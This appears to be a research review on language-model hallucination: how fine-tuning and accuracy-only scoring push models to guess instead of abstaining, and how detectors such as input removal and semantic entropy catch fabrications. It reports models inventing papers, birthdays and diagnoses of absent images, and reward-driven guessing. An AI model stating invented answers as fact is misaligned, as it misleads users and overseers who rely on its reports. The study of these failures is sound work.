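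If a familiar name switches off the default, a model should make mistakes when it recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined. The known-answer concepts were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers weakened them enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. This is a single example, but the intervention makes it good evidence that a familiar name can cause a fabrication.

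### What fills the gap

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model answers a question about something it never learned, the content of its answer comes largely from fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions and answers. If a fine-tuning question is about something the model never learned, the model can't work out why the given answer is right, but it can still reduce its training error by learning which answers such questions usually have. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". In ordinary fine-tuning, the blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples.

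They tested the idea by training two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. For the first, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, the right answer to the unfamiliar questions was always B or C, each half the time. Both models gave sensible answers to familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards choosing all four letters equally often, and the second drifted towards choosing B half the time and C the other half.

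The same method can teach a model to abstain. The researchers took a set of trivia questions and replaced the answers to the unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The resulting model gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. They trained a second model with just as many "I don't know" answers, but assigned them to questions at random. It abstained at about the same rate whether or not it had learned the answer, so the difference came from which training questions had the "I don't know" label.

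Rewards can have the same effect. In one experiment a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, answering could never score worse than abstaining, and the model learned to guess. It learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored 0, because answering then had a higher expected score only if the probability of being correct was above 0.6.

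For longer answers, Kang and colleagues trained a model using scores from a second model, which avoided overrating unfamiliar claims. In the trained model's summaries of books and films, 80% of the statements were true, compared with 45% after ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary model described *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog. The retrained model called it a series of short films with puppets, which is vaguer and closer to the truth.

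Later results fit the idea that further training sets the default, though they don't show that unfamiliar examples are the cause. Jung and Gonen found that the medical model MedGemma made up information about invented medical terms in 47% of replies, compared with 90% for a general Gemma model of the same size. Mistral, by contrast, fabricated more often after further training on specialist material. Its rate rose from 67% to 76% on medical terms in a biomedical version, and from 64% to 90% on legal terms in a legal version.

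A blind guess ignores the name in the question, so it can't explain everything. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Karpathy was at least a paper in Karpathy's field. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) suggests how a model gets from a name to a plausible answer. For some kinds of fact, a single formula comes close to converting the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer:

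answer ≈ W × subject + b

W and b are the same for every subject, so the formula also produces an answer for a subject that doesn't exist. For example, if it worked well for native languages, it would produce "Japanese" for an invented name that sounded Japanese. The researchers asked four models for 15 kinds of fact about invented subjects. The better such a formula fitted a kind of fact, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

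Different models can invent the same names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) had five leading models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, write code almost 200,000 times. All five invented the same 104 names of software packages. Here the models supplied the names themselves, but the overlap suggests that they learned similar naming patterns. It is also a security risk, because an attacker could register one of these names and wait for programmers to install the package.

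### From repeating to inventing

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginning of a list, such as "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", where Haru Tanemura is a made-up name. They tested the Pythia models, a family trained on identical data in several sizes. Models with under a billion parameters filled about 15% of the list with inventions, and larger ones more than 30%. The smaller models mostly repeated themselves, which is a cruder way to fill a list, and none of them abstained.

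Longer pretraining and training as an assistant usually made models repeat themselves less and invent more. Within a single answer the order was reversed, so a model asked for 25 colours of the Olympic rings might begin with real ones, move on to invented ones and end by repeating itself.

The scoring makes the trend look worse than it is. Ivgi and colleagues counted an invented title as a hallucination only the first time it appeared, so a model that listed the same false title 25 times scored one hallucination and 24 repetitions. Every Pythia model kept answering, so the larger ones differed mainly in inventing more varied answers. The prompt also asked for 25 items from models that had mostly learned only to continue text. By contrast, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 often stopped early or changed the subject.

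Later tests show that stronger models still invent things, but they don't show that invention keeps rising with size. When Qwen 3 models were asked what made-up events and titles referred to, they fabricated answers in 31% of replies at 1.7 billion parameters, 10% at 14 billion and 24% at 32 billion. In *HalluLens*, the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, did best. Llama 3.3 70B accepted recombined names as real far more often than Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, so training evidently matters at least as much as size.

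Some reasoning models also fail by never finishing their replies. When asked where invented terms came from, GPT-OSS 20B finished only a quarter of its replies at the medium reasoning setting. It fabricated in 44% of those, compared with 73% at the low setting. The lower rate doesn't necessarily show an improvement, because the unfinished replies may have been the most likely to contain fabrications.

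### Unknown names and half-known names

A half-known name can make fabrication more or less likely. It makes the model more willing to answer, but it also improves the chance that the answer is right. The outcome depends on how often the model answers when it knows nothing. Call that share a, and let familiarity f run from 0 for an invented name to 1 for a very well-known one. Suppose that the share of questions answered rises evenly from a to 1, and that a share f of the answers is right. Then:

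fabrication rate = [a + (1 − a)f] × (1 − f)

| Familiarity | Cautious model (a = 10%) | Model that usually answers (a = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 10% |

The cautious model fabricates most at intermediate familiarity, and the other at zero familiarity. The pattern changes at a = 50%, because a little familiarity then adds as many new answers as it corrects old ones.

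The results in *HalluLens* roughly match this. Bang and colleagues also asked each model 5,000 short questions about Wikipedia pages, which the models had probably seen in training but often only partly learned. Eleven of the 13 models answered these questions wrongly more often than they accepted invented businesses, events and products (43% against 19% for GPT-4o). The two exceptions were both Mistral models, the only ones that accepted more than half of the invented names, and their two rates were nearly equal (75% and 78% for Mistral 7B). The comparison is loose because the two tests asked different kinds of question and a wrong answer isn't always a fabrication.

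The formula assumes that recognition and knowledge grow together. Fabrication should be worse when a name looks more familiar than the model's knowledge warrants, as with Karpathy. The recombined species are an extreme case because their names contain real words but there are no facts about them to learn. GPT-4o accepted 66% of these names overall.

Places seem to have a similar effect. Bang and colleagues grouped their invented businesses and events by how often books mention the city or country. According to the appendix, models were most likely to accept those in moderately well-known places. The main text reports the opposite, but its explanation, that models refuse less at the edge of their knowledge, fits only the appendix's result.

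A half-known name can also mislead a model that learned the right fact. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial data in which some facts appeared more often than others. The models tended to give the more common facts in place of the rarer ones, and the error rate rose by a similar amount each time the imbalance grew tenfold.

Fabrication probably peaks at partial signal in models that usually decline when they don't recognise a name, and at zero signal in models that answer almost anything. The evidence is indirect, because most of these experiments compared extremes. Jung and Gonen included real terms and names that appeared at most 15 times in their text collection, and found that models which abstained more on invented names also abstained more on rare ones (a correlation of 0.755, against 0.322 for common names). But this doesn't show whether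 invented or rare names led to more fabrication. Kang and colleagues say that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions. Testing the names that Ferrando and colleagues discarded, about which a model got exactly one fact right, would be a good way to look for the peak.

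## Why training leads models to answer instead of abstaining

How often a model fabricates depends heavily on how readily it answers when it knows nothing, which training determines. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that pretraining makes a model err on rarely mentioned facts, and that the model continues to guess after post-training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

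For example, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. The real date is in autumn.

### Errors on rare facts

A model fresh from pretraining would make such mistakes even if everything in its training text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks, generating statements and sorting them. The list to sort is half true statements from the training text and half false ones picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of false statements it could make. The error rate in generation then has a lower limit:

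error rate ≥ 2 × share of the list sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements the model could make. δ is the difference between the total probability of all the statements above the cutoff in the model and their total probability in the training text.

The proof shows that both kinds of sorting error lead to false output. If a false statement is above the cutoff, the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E. If true statements are below the cutoff and δ is small, the model must put about as much total probability below the cutoff as those statements have in the training text. Each true statement there can have a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E, and false statements must account for the rest. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the list.

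Suppose the training text never gives a person's birthday, so the model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date false and gets half the list wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a randomly chosen date is wrong.

To estimate how many such gaps a model has, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing that counts the facts appearing exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a text are one-offs, then about 20% of further birthdays from the same source will be new to the model. A model straight out of pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections:

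error rate ≥ share of one-offs − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the limit falls from 20% to about 18% with 100 million examples and to about 8% with 1 million.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and people rarely write "I don't know" where a reader would expect someone's birthday. A model that always replied "I don't know" would therefore avoid all errors but be bad at predicting text.

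The theory also covers errors that aren't caused by missing signal. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained everything needed to count them. This is probably because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counts correctly.

According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything that can occur in the source documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version lets the researcher choose which statements count as errors, but it assumes the training text contains none of them.

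### The value of a guess

Post-training could teach the model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual scoring discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

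Take a question on which the model's best guess has a 25% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the guess is worth 0.25 on average and abstaining is worth 0. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the guess is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so the model does better to abstain. For a confidence of p and a penalty of k:

average score for answering = p − k(1 − p)

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away k points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) if it answers, which is above zero only if p is above k/(1 + k). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75%, but their formula gives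 3.) They also want testers to state the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it.

The table shows the average score for answering as the signal falls and the best guess gets worse:

| Chance that the best guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 0.3% (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |

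When wrong answers carry no penalty, the expected score for answering falls as the signal weakens, but never below the zero for abstaining. Less signal therefore makes answers wrong more often without giving the model a reason to abstain, even when no answer can be right and both choices score zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that this also applies to models that can search, since guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

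Accuracy-only scoring should also make fabrication rise steadily as the signal falls, while a penalty for wrong answers should make it peak just above the confidence threshold. A model that always guesses is wrong 5% of the time in the top row and 99.7% of the time in the bottom row. A model that responds perfectly to a penalty of 1 is wrong 5% of the time in the top row, 40% in the next and never in the last two, where it abstains. Models asked about half-known names showed signs of both patterns.

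### Similar knowledge, different fabrication

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark asks short factual questions. In August 2025 OpenAI published results for two small reasoning models without web access, and a later post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), added how often they abstained:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

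For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered about 51 more than the newer model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. It scores higher on accuracy, but a penalty of more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

The two models apparently had about the same knowledge, so most of the difference in fabrication must come from how readily they answered. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was not very cautious, since 54% of its answers were wrong. The larger gpt-5-thinking changed much less from its predecessor, o3. It got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3.

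AA-Omniscience, a closed-book benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors: its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only four of 40 models scored above zero when the company introduced it in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. It answered 54% of the questions correctly and 88% of the rest wrongly (its hallucination rate), according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

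A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the lowest hallucination rate among models that get at least 45% right. The published scores are enough to work out the full split for three models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% |
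| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 2% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

The newer Gemini model answers nearly the same share of questions correctly as the older one but gives far fewer wrong answers, much as with OpenAI's two small models. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis has since revised the benchmark. Even so, a leading model can now abstain on most questions it doesn't know the answer to.

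Other leading models still guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra ranked second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The figures in the table imply a hallucination rate of 69% for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic ran the public part of the same benchmark on Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. Its net score (right minus wrong answers, as a share of all questions) was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. The extra right and wrong answers that Mythos 5.1 gave by abstaining less must therefore have roughly cancelled out. If the two models knew the same amount, about half of the extra answers were right. At that rate, answering and abstaining score the same when each wrong answer loses one point, but a benchmark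 that measured only accuracy would show an improvement.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

The questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have answers, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out essential information. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The researchers tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should have.

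Llama 3.1 abstained about equally often with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. OpenAI suggests that size may not help because a small model that has learned no Māori can abstain when asked a question in it, but a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on maths and science questions, the subjects they had trained on most, and often invented facts missing from the questions. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

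The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did on maths problems with a missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't report this in their answers. This again suggests that the models have a low threshold for answering.

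Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, to find out which stage is responsible. In the first stage the model learned to imitate example answers, and in the second it learned which of two answers people prefer. Both stages tended to increase abstention on most kinds of question. In the last stage the model was rewarded for maths answers and other outputs that a program can check, and it abstained less afterwards. This is close to direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' view, because it links a right-or-wrong reward to a drop in abstention within one model.

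Rewards can't explain the whole effect. The two reasoning models that abstained 24% less had learned to reason by imitating text from another model, without any rewards of their own. Tülu's abstention on questions that lacked essential context also dropped sharply in the first training stage, before any right-or-wrong reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples used in that stage included too few questions of this kind. Of the benchmark's questions, these most resemble prompts with a missing file or an insufficient page, so a lack of suitable examples may matter more than rewards when inputs carry little signal.

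Reasoning training does not always reduce abstention. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI later rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not do a task, and the model abstained more often than o3 on AbstentionBench. Abstention seems to depend more on what a developer rewards than on whether the model reasons.

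### Whether leaderboards are to blame

Kalai and colleagues examined benchmarks, not how any company trains its models. Leaderboards can cause fabrication only if developers choose their training methods, or the versions they release, partly by accuracy scores. OpenAI says in a post that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess, and as a developer it is well placed to know. But it gives no example of a decision that a leaderboard changed, and it acknowledges in the same post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

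If training rewards only right answers, a model earns more reward on average by guessing than by abstaining, even when leaderboards have no influence on how it is trained. This seems to have happened in Tülu's last stage of training. Developers can also resist pressure from leaderboards. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although its accuracy on SimpleQA was 2 points below its predecessor's, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon abstains so often that it misses many questions it might have answered correctly. Google may have been aiming for a high score on a leaderboard that penalises errors, in which case leaderboards do influence developers and can help reduce fabrication.

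### Whether base models are calibrated

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply, for instance 70% of the time when it assigns them 70%. The lower limit on errors depends on a weak form of calibration, a small δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining ensures that δ is small. If it were large, scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would help the model predict its training text better, and training would already have made such an easy improvement.

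The main evidence for the theory is a pair of charts from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The charts cover multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to spread its probability over four letters, so they don't show how well calibrated it was when it wrote a date or a biography. But the theory requires calibration at only one cutoff, which is much easier to achieve than calibration at every level of confidence.

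The change after reinforcement learning also limits what the theorem can explain. The theorem shows that a calibrated base model must make errors, but a chatbot is no longer a base model. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of answers, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know".

Poor calibration after post-training causes a problem for their remedy, because a penalty for wrong answers only works if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. It therefore answers, and loses 0.6 points per question on average. *CalibraRL* (2026) measured a similar average gap between confidence and accuracy, about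 32 percentage points, in a model that answers from retrieved text. Many of that model's wrong answers had a confidence above 80%.

### Whether penalties work in practice

Kang and colleagues showed that penalties during training can change a model's behaviour. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty teaches only one confidence threshold. A hospital that requires 95% confidence and a quiz app that requires only 30% would need separately trained models. The paper describes training a single model to follow whatever target applies, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

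*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the confidence from the decision to answer. The model gives an answer together with a confidence p, and in one version of the method its reward is:

reward = c − (p − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 25% chance of being right, a model that reports 25% confidence scores 0.06 on average, while one that reports 95% scores −0.43. A model therefore scores highest when its reported confidence is accurate, and the service's operator can withhold answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

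Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too often. *CalibraRL* examined questions to which a model had replied "I don't know" and checked how often its other attempts at the same question were right. If most were right, the model had probably abstained when it could have answered correctly. The method therefore adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how well the model does on each question.

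The paper on explicit confidence targets relies mainly on questions with checkable answers and counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. A model trained this way could learn to abstain when asked about obscure dates but still describe a photograph that nobody attached. Anthropic's tests gave some reason to expect this, because noticing a missing attachment seemed to be a partly separate skill from recognising an unknown fact.

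### What priors explain and what scoring explains

In the pretraining half of Kalai and colleagues' account, a model that lacks a fact falls back on its prior, which is what similar text usually contains. Scoring then encourages the model to state the result as an answer. This explains the gap between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which a difference in what they had learned could hardly produce. It also explains why answers are specific and unhedged, since a test that requires an exact date gives no credit for "sometime in autumn", while "30 September" might be right.

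A model with an overprecise prior would be sure of one answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, so its probability must have been spread over many dates. It answered anyway, which fits a low threshold for answering. Claude's repeated melanoma diagnoses look more like an overprecise prior.

Scoring doesn't determine what a model fabricates. All 364 wrong birthdays earn the same score, and so do all wrong diagnoses, so only the prior can explain why a model prefers melanoma to a harmless mole, or why Whisper transcribes silence as "thanks for watching". Whisper learned only by predicting transcripts, so a model can fabricate speech even without training that rewards guesses.

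The scoring account has trouble explaining why cues in the prompt affect whether a model answers. If guessing always scores better than abstaining, a model should answer whatever the wording, but Claude stopped diagnosing the missing photograph when "mole" was changed to "lesion". Under the prior account, some cues can count as evidence, such as a line stating that there is one attachment. But that account doesn't explain why MedGemma began to diagnose black pictures of retinas when the abstain option moved up the list.

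Researchers could separate the effect of scoring from that of the prior by training two copies of one base model on the same questions, penalising wrong answers in only one, and testing both on missing and degraded pictures. If scoring controls whether a model answers, the penalised copy should abstain more often. The two copies should still invent much the same things when they do answer if the prior supplies the content.

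## Detecting an empty input and getting the model to abstain

Developers who build a product on another company's model can rarely change its training, but they can control what enters the prompt and which answers reach the user. The easiest remedies therefore don't rely on the model's judgment.

### Checks before the model runs

An ordinary program can check whether a file arrived and opens, and whether a tool returned an error. It can also search the prompt for unfilled template slots, like those in Anthropic's tests. This search takes almost no compute and works however the user words the request.

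A program can detect blank and scrambled pictures by compressing them. An all-black picture compresses to almost nothing because every pixel is the same, while random static hardly compresses because no pixel helps to predict its neighbours. Most photographs fall in between, so the program can flag both extremes. For sound, a voice detector can stop a silent recording before Whisper transcribes it as "thanks for watching". These checks raise some false alarms, such as when a user deliberately sends the blank back page of a form. They also can't detect that an intact X-ray belongs to another patient.

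If a check fails, the software should ask for the file again instead of passing the request on. In Vohra's test, a rule that kept the diagnosis field empty whenever no image had arrived would have stopped all 94 melanoma diagnoses. If the software tells the model how many attachments there are, it should count only the files that opened, since a false count makes mirages more likely.

### Withdrawing the input and comparing the answers

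A picture can arrive intact and still have no influence on the answer. To detect this, a tester can run the input-removal test many times and compare how often each answer occurs with and without the picture. One measure of the difference is:

distance = ½ × Σ |share with the input − share without it|

The distance is 0% if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 100% if they have nothing in common. Here are invented results for three patients who each send a photograph of a mole:

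| Photograph | Melanoma | Harmless mole | Declines | Distance from no photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Patient A | 72% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Patient B | 10% | 88% | 2% | 68% |
| Patient C | 97% | 3% | 0% | 27% |

Patient A's photograph made almost no difference to the model's answer. Patient B's clearly mattered. Patient C's mattered too, raising the odds of melanoma against a harmless mole from 3.5:1 to about 32:1, although the distance is modest because the model already favoured melanoma. A tester who ran each prompt only once would probably get "melanoma" for A, for C and for no photograph, and might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored C's photograph as well as A's.

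The test also needs enough runs. With 100 runs per prompt, chance typically moves the difference between two shares near 70% by six or seven points, so patient A's two-point difference could easily be chance. With ten runs per prompt, the typical movement is about 20 points.

An answer that stays the same when the input is removed can still be correct, and the model may still have used the input. For example, a model asked the colour of a banana in a picture may answer "yellow" with or without the picture, because bananas are usually yellow. Removing the picture doesn't show whether the model used it, because this test measures whether the input changed the answer, not whether the input supports it. Replacing the picture is more informative here. If the model answers "black" when the tester substitutes a black banana, the picture does influence the answer.

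*Mirage Probes* measures how guessable a question is by comparing the log probability of the right answer given the question with its log probability given only "What is the answer?". For one small model, the question text raised the log probability by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, the benchmark of academic subjects, and lowered it by 0.41 on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, the MMMU-Pro questions made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable without any picture. When the model still answers correctly without the picture, it may therefore be using real knowledge on MMMU-Pro, but is more likely to be making a lucky guess on VQA-RAD.

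A changed answer can also mislead. *Mirage Probes* sets aside cases in which the model describes a picture both with and without one but gives different answers, because it may have used the real picture or may have guessed differently once any picture was present. A third set of runs with an unrelated picture would help distinguish these possibilities. If a hospital's software attaches the wrong patient's X-ray, removing it may well change the answer, so the input-removal test would not reveal the mistake.

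Whether an answer should match what the model says without any text depends on which source the user wants the answer to come from. Setiawan kept only the answers that matched, which makes sense when the text might be false. A person who wants to know what a particular document says needs the opposite rule, which keeps only the answers that differ.

### Semantic entropy

When there is no input to remove, as in a closed-book question, a tester can ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning.

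Suppose someone asks when Storyhouse opened, the Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist. The procedure starts by sampling ten answers at a setting that allows normal randomness. A second model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "It opened in 2015" and "Storyhouse first welcomed customers in 2015" belong together. The share of answers in each group serves as its probability p:

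| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | 40% | 0.529 |
| 2012 | 3 | 30% | 0.521 |
| 2018 | 2 | 20% | 0.464 |
| 1998 | 1 | 10% | 0.332 |

The last column adds up to about 1.85 bits, which is the semantic entropy. The system withholds the answer if the entropy is above a threshold the developer chose. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well. Counting also works for commercial models whose probabilities users can't see.

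Grouping by meaning is the important step. Ten differently worded answers have a wording-based entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if they all state that Paris is the capital of France and so have a semantic entropy of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions from five datasets, using chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the questions came with passages, which they left out because the models made too few mistakes when given them. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one; guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. Even with semantic entropy, a wrong answer got a lower uncertainty score than a right one about a fifth of the time.

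Some of these failures come from how the method groups answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, though every answer was right. The method can also group different answers together. In an example from the same research group's blog post, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis. According to the post, the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

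### When the model repeats the same invention

Semantic entropy won't catch a model that makes the same mistake consistently, as Farquhar acknowledged in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024). Claude diagnosed melanoma without a photograph so often that ten samples would all be melanoma 54% of the time, giving an entropy of zero. The method would work better on DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different birthdays, or on Gemini 3 Pro, whose diagnoses of missing scans varied.

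Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that vary from one sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that persist through every rewording. A model's description of a missing photograph could be either kind, so a paper that reports success at detecting confabulations may not have tested the kind a reader has in mind.

How often a model repeats the same invented answer depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one dataset. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that as models grew, repeated errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, while errors that varied between samples became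 much rarer. If that continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors.

Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy on these repeated errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Much of that drop follows from counting an error as repeated only if all 15 samples agreed with the main answer. Such errors have almost the lowest possible entropy, so correct answers could hardly score lower. The result confirms that semantic entropy misses repeated errors, but it doesn't show how well the method would do on an ordinary mix of errors.

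In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute confident errors to post-training. They compared five base models with their assistant versions on 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%, measured as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Post-training multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35. When the researchers sampled the assistants ten more times on the questions that had produced confident errors, the assistants repeated 68.4% of the errors identically every time.

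Confident errors were still only about 5% to 16% of the assistants' errors. Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for assistants. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues got from models that had also been post-trained. Huang and colleagues sampled with less randomness, and if they used mainly confident errors for the comparison, a low AUROC was nearly guaranteed.

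Rewording the question between samples should expose some of the inventions that a model repeats. Claude's melanoma diagnoses, for example, would have split sharply across five samples with "mole" and five with "lesion". Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were enough to classify most errors reliably.

A second model can also help catch errors, since different models often repeat different ones. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did so on only 9.6% of them. But five leading models all invented the same 104 software packages, so agreement between models doesn't prove an answer is correct either.

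### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model for a confidence estimate takes less compute than drawing ten samples. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried two versions of this with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one, the model proposed an answer and was then asked whether it was true. The researchers used the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence. This worked better when the second prompt also listed other answers the model had sampled.

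In the other version, they trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would get the question right. The predicted probability rose when the prompt included a relevant document, even though the training examples had contained no documents, so it partly measured how much signal the input carried. But the probabilities were often wrong on new kinds of task, for example when a model trained on trivia predicted its success at programming.

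Later results have been mixed. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that the probability of "True" still ranks right answers above wrong ones in conversations, but hardly changes when a user asks the question again. Small assistant models do much worse when they have to state their confidence as a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities are a better guide to whether they are right.

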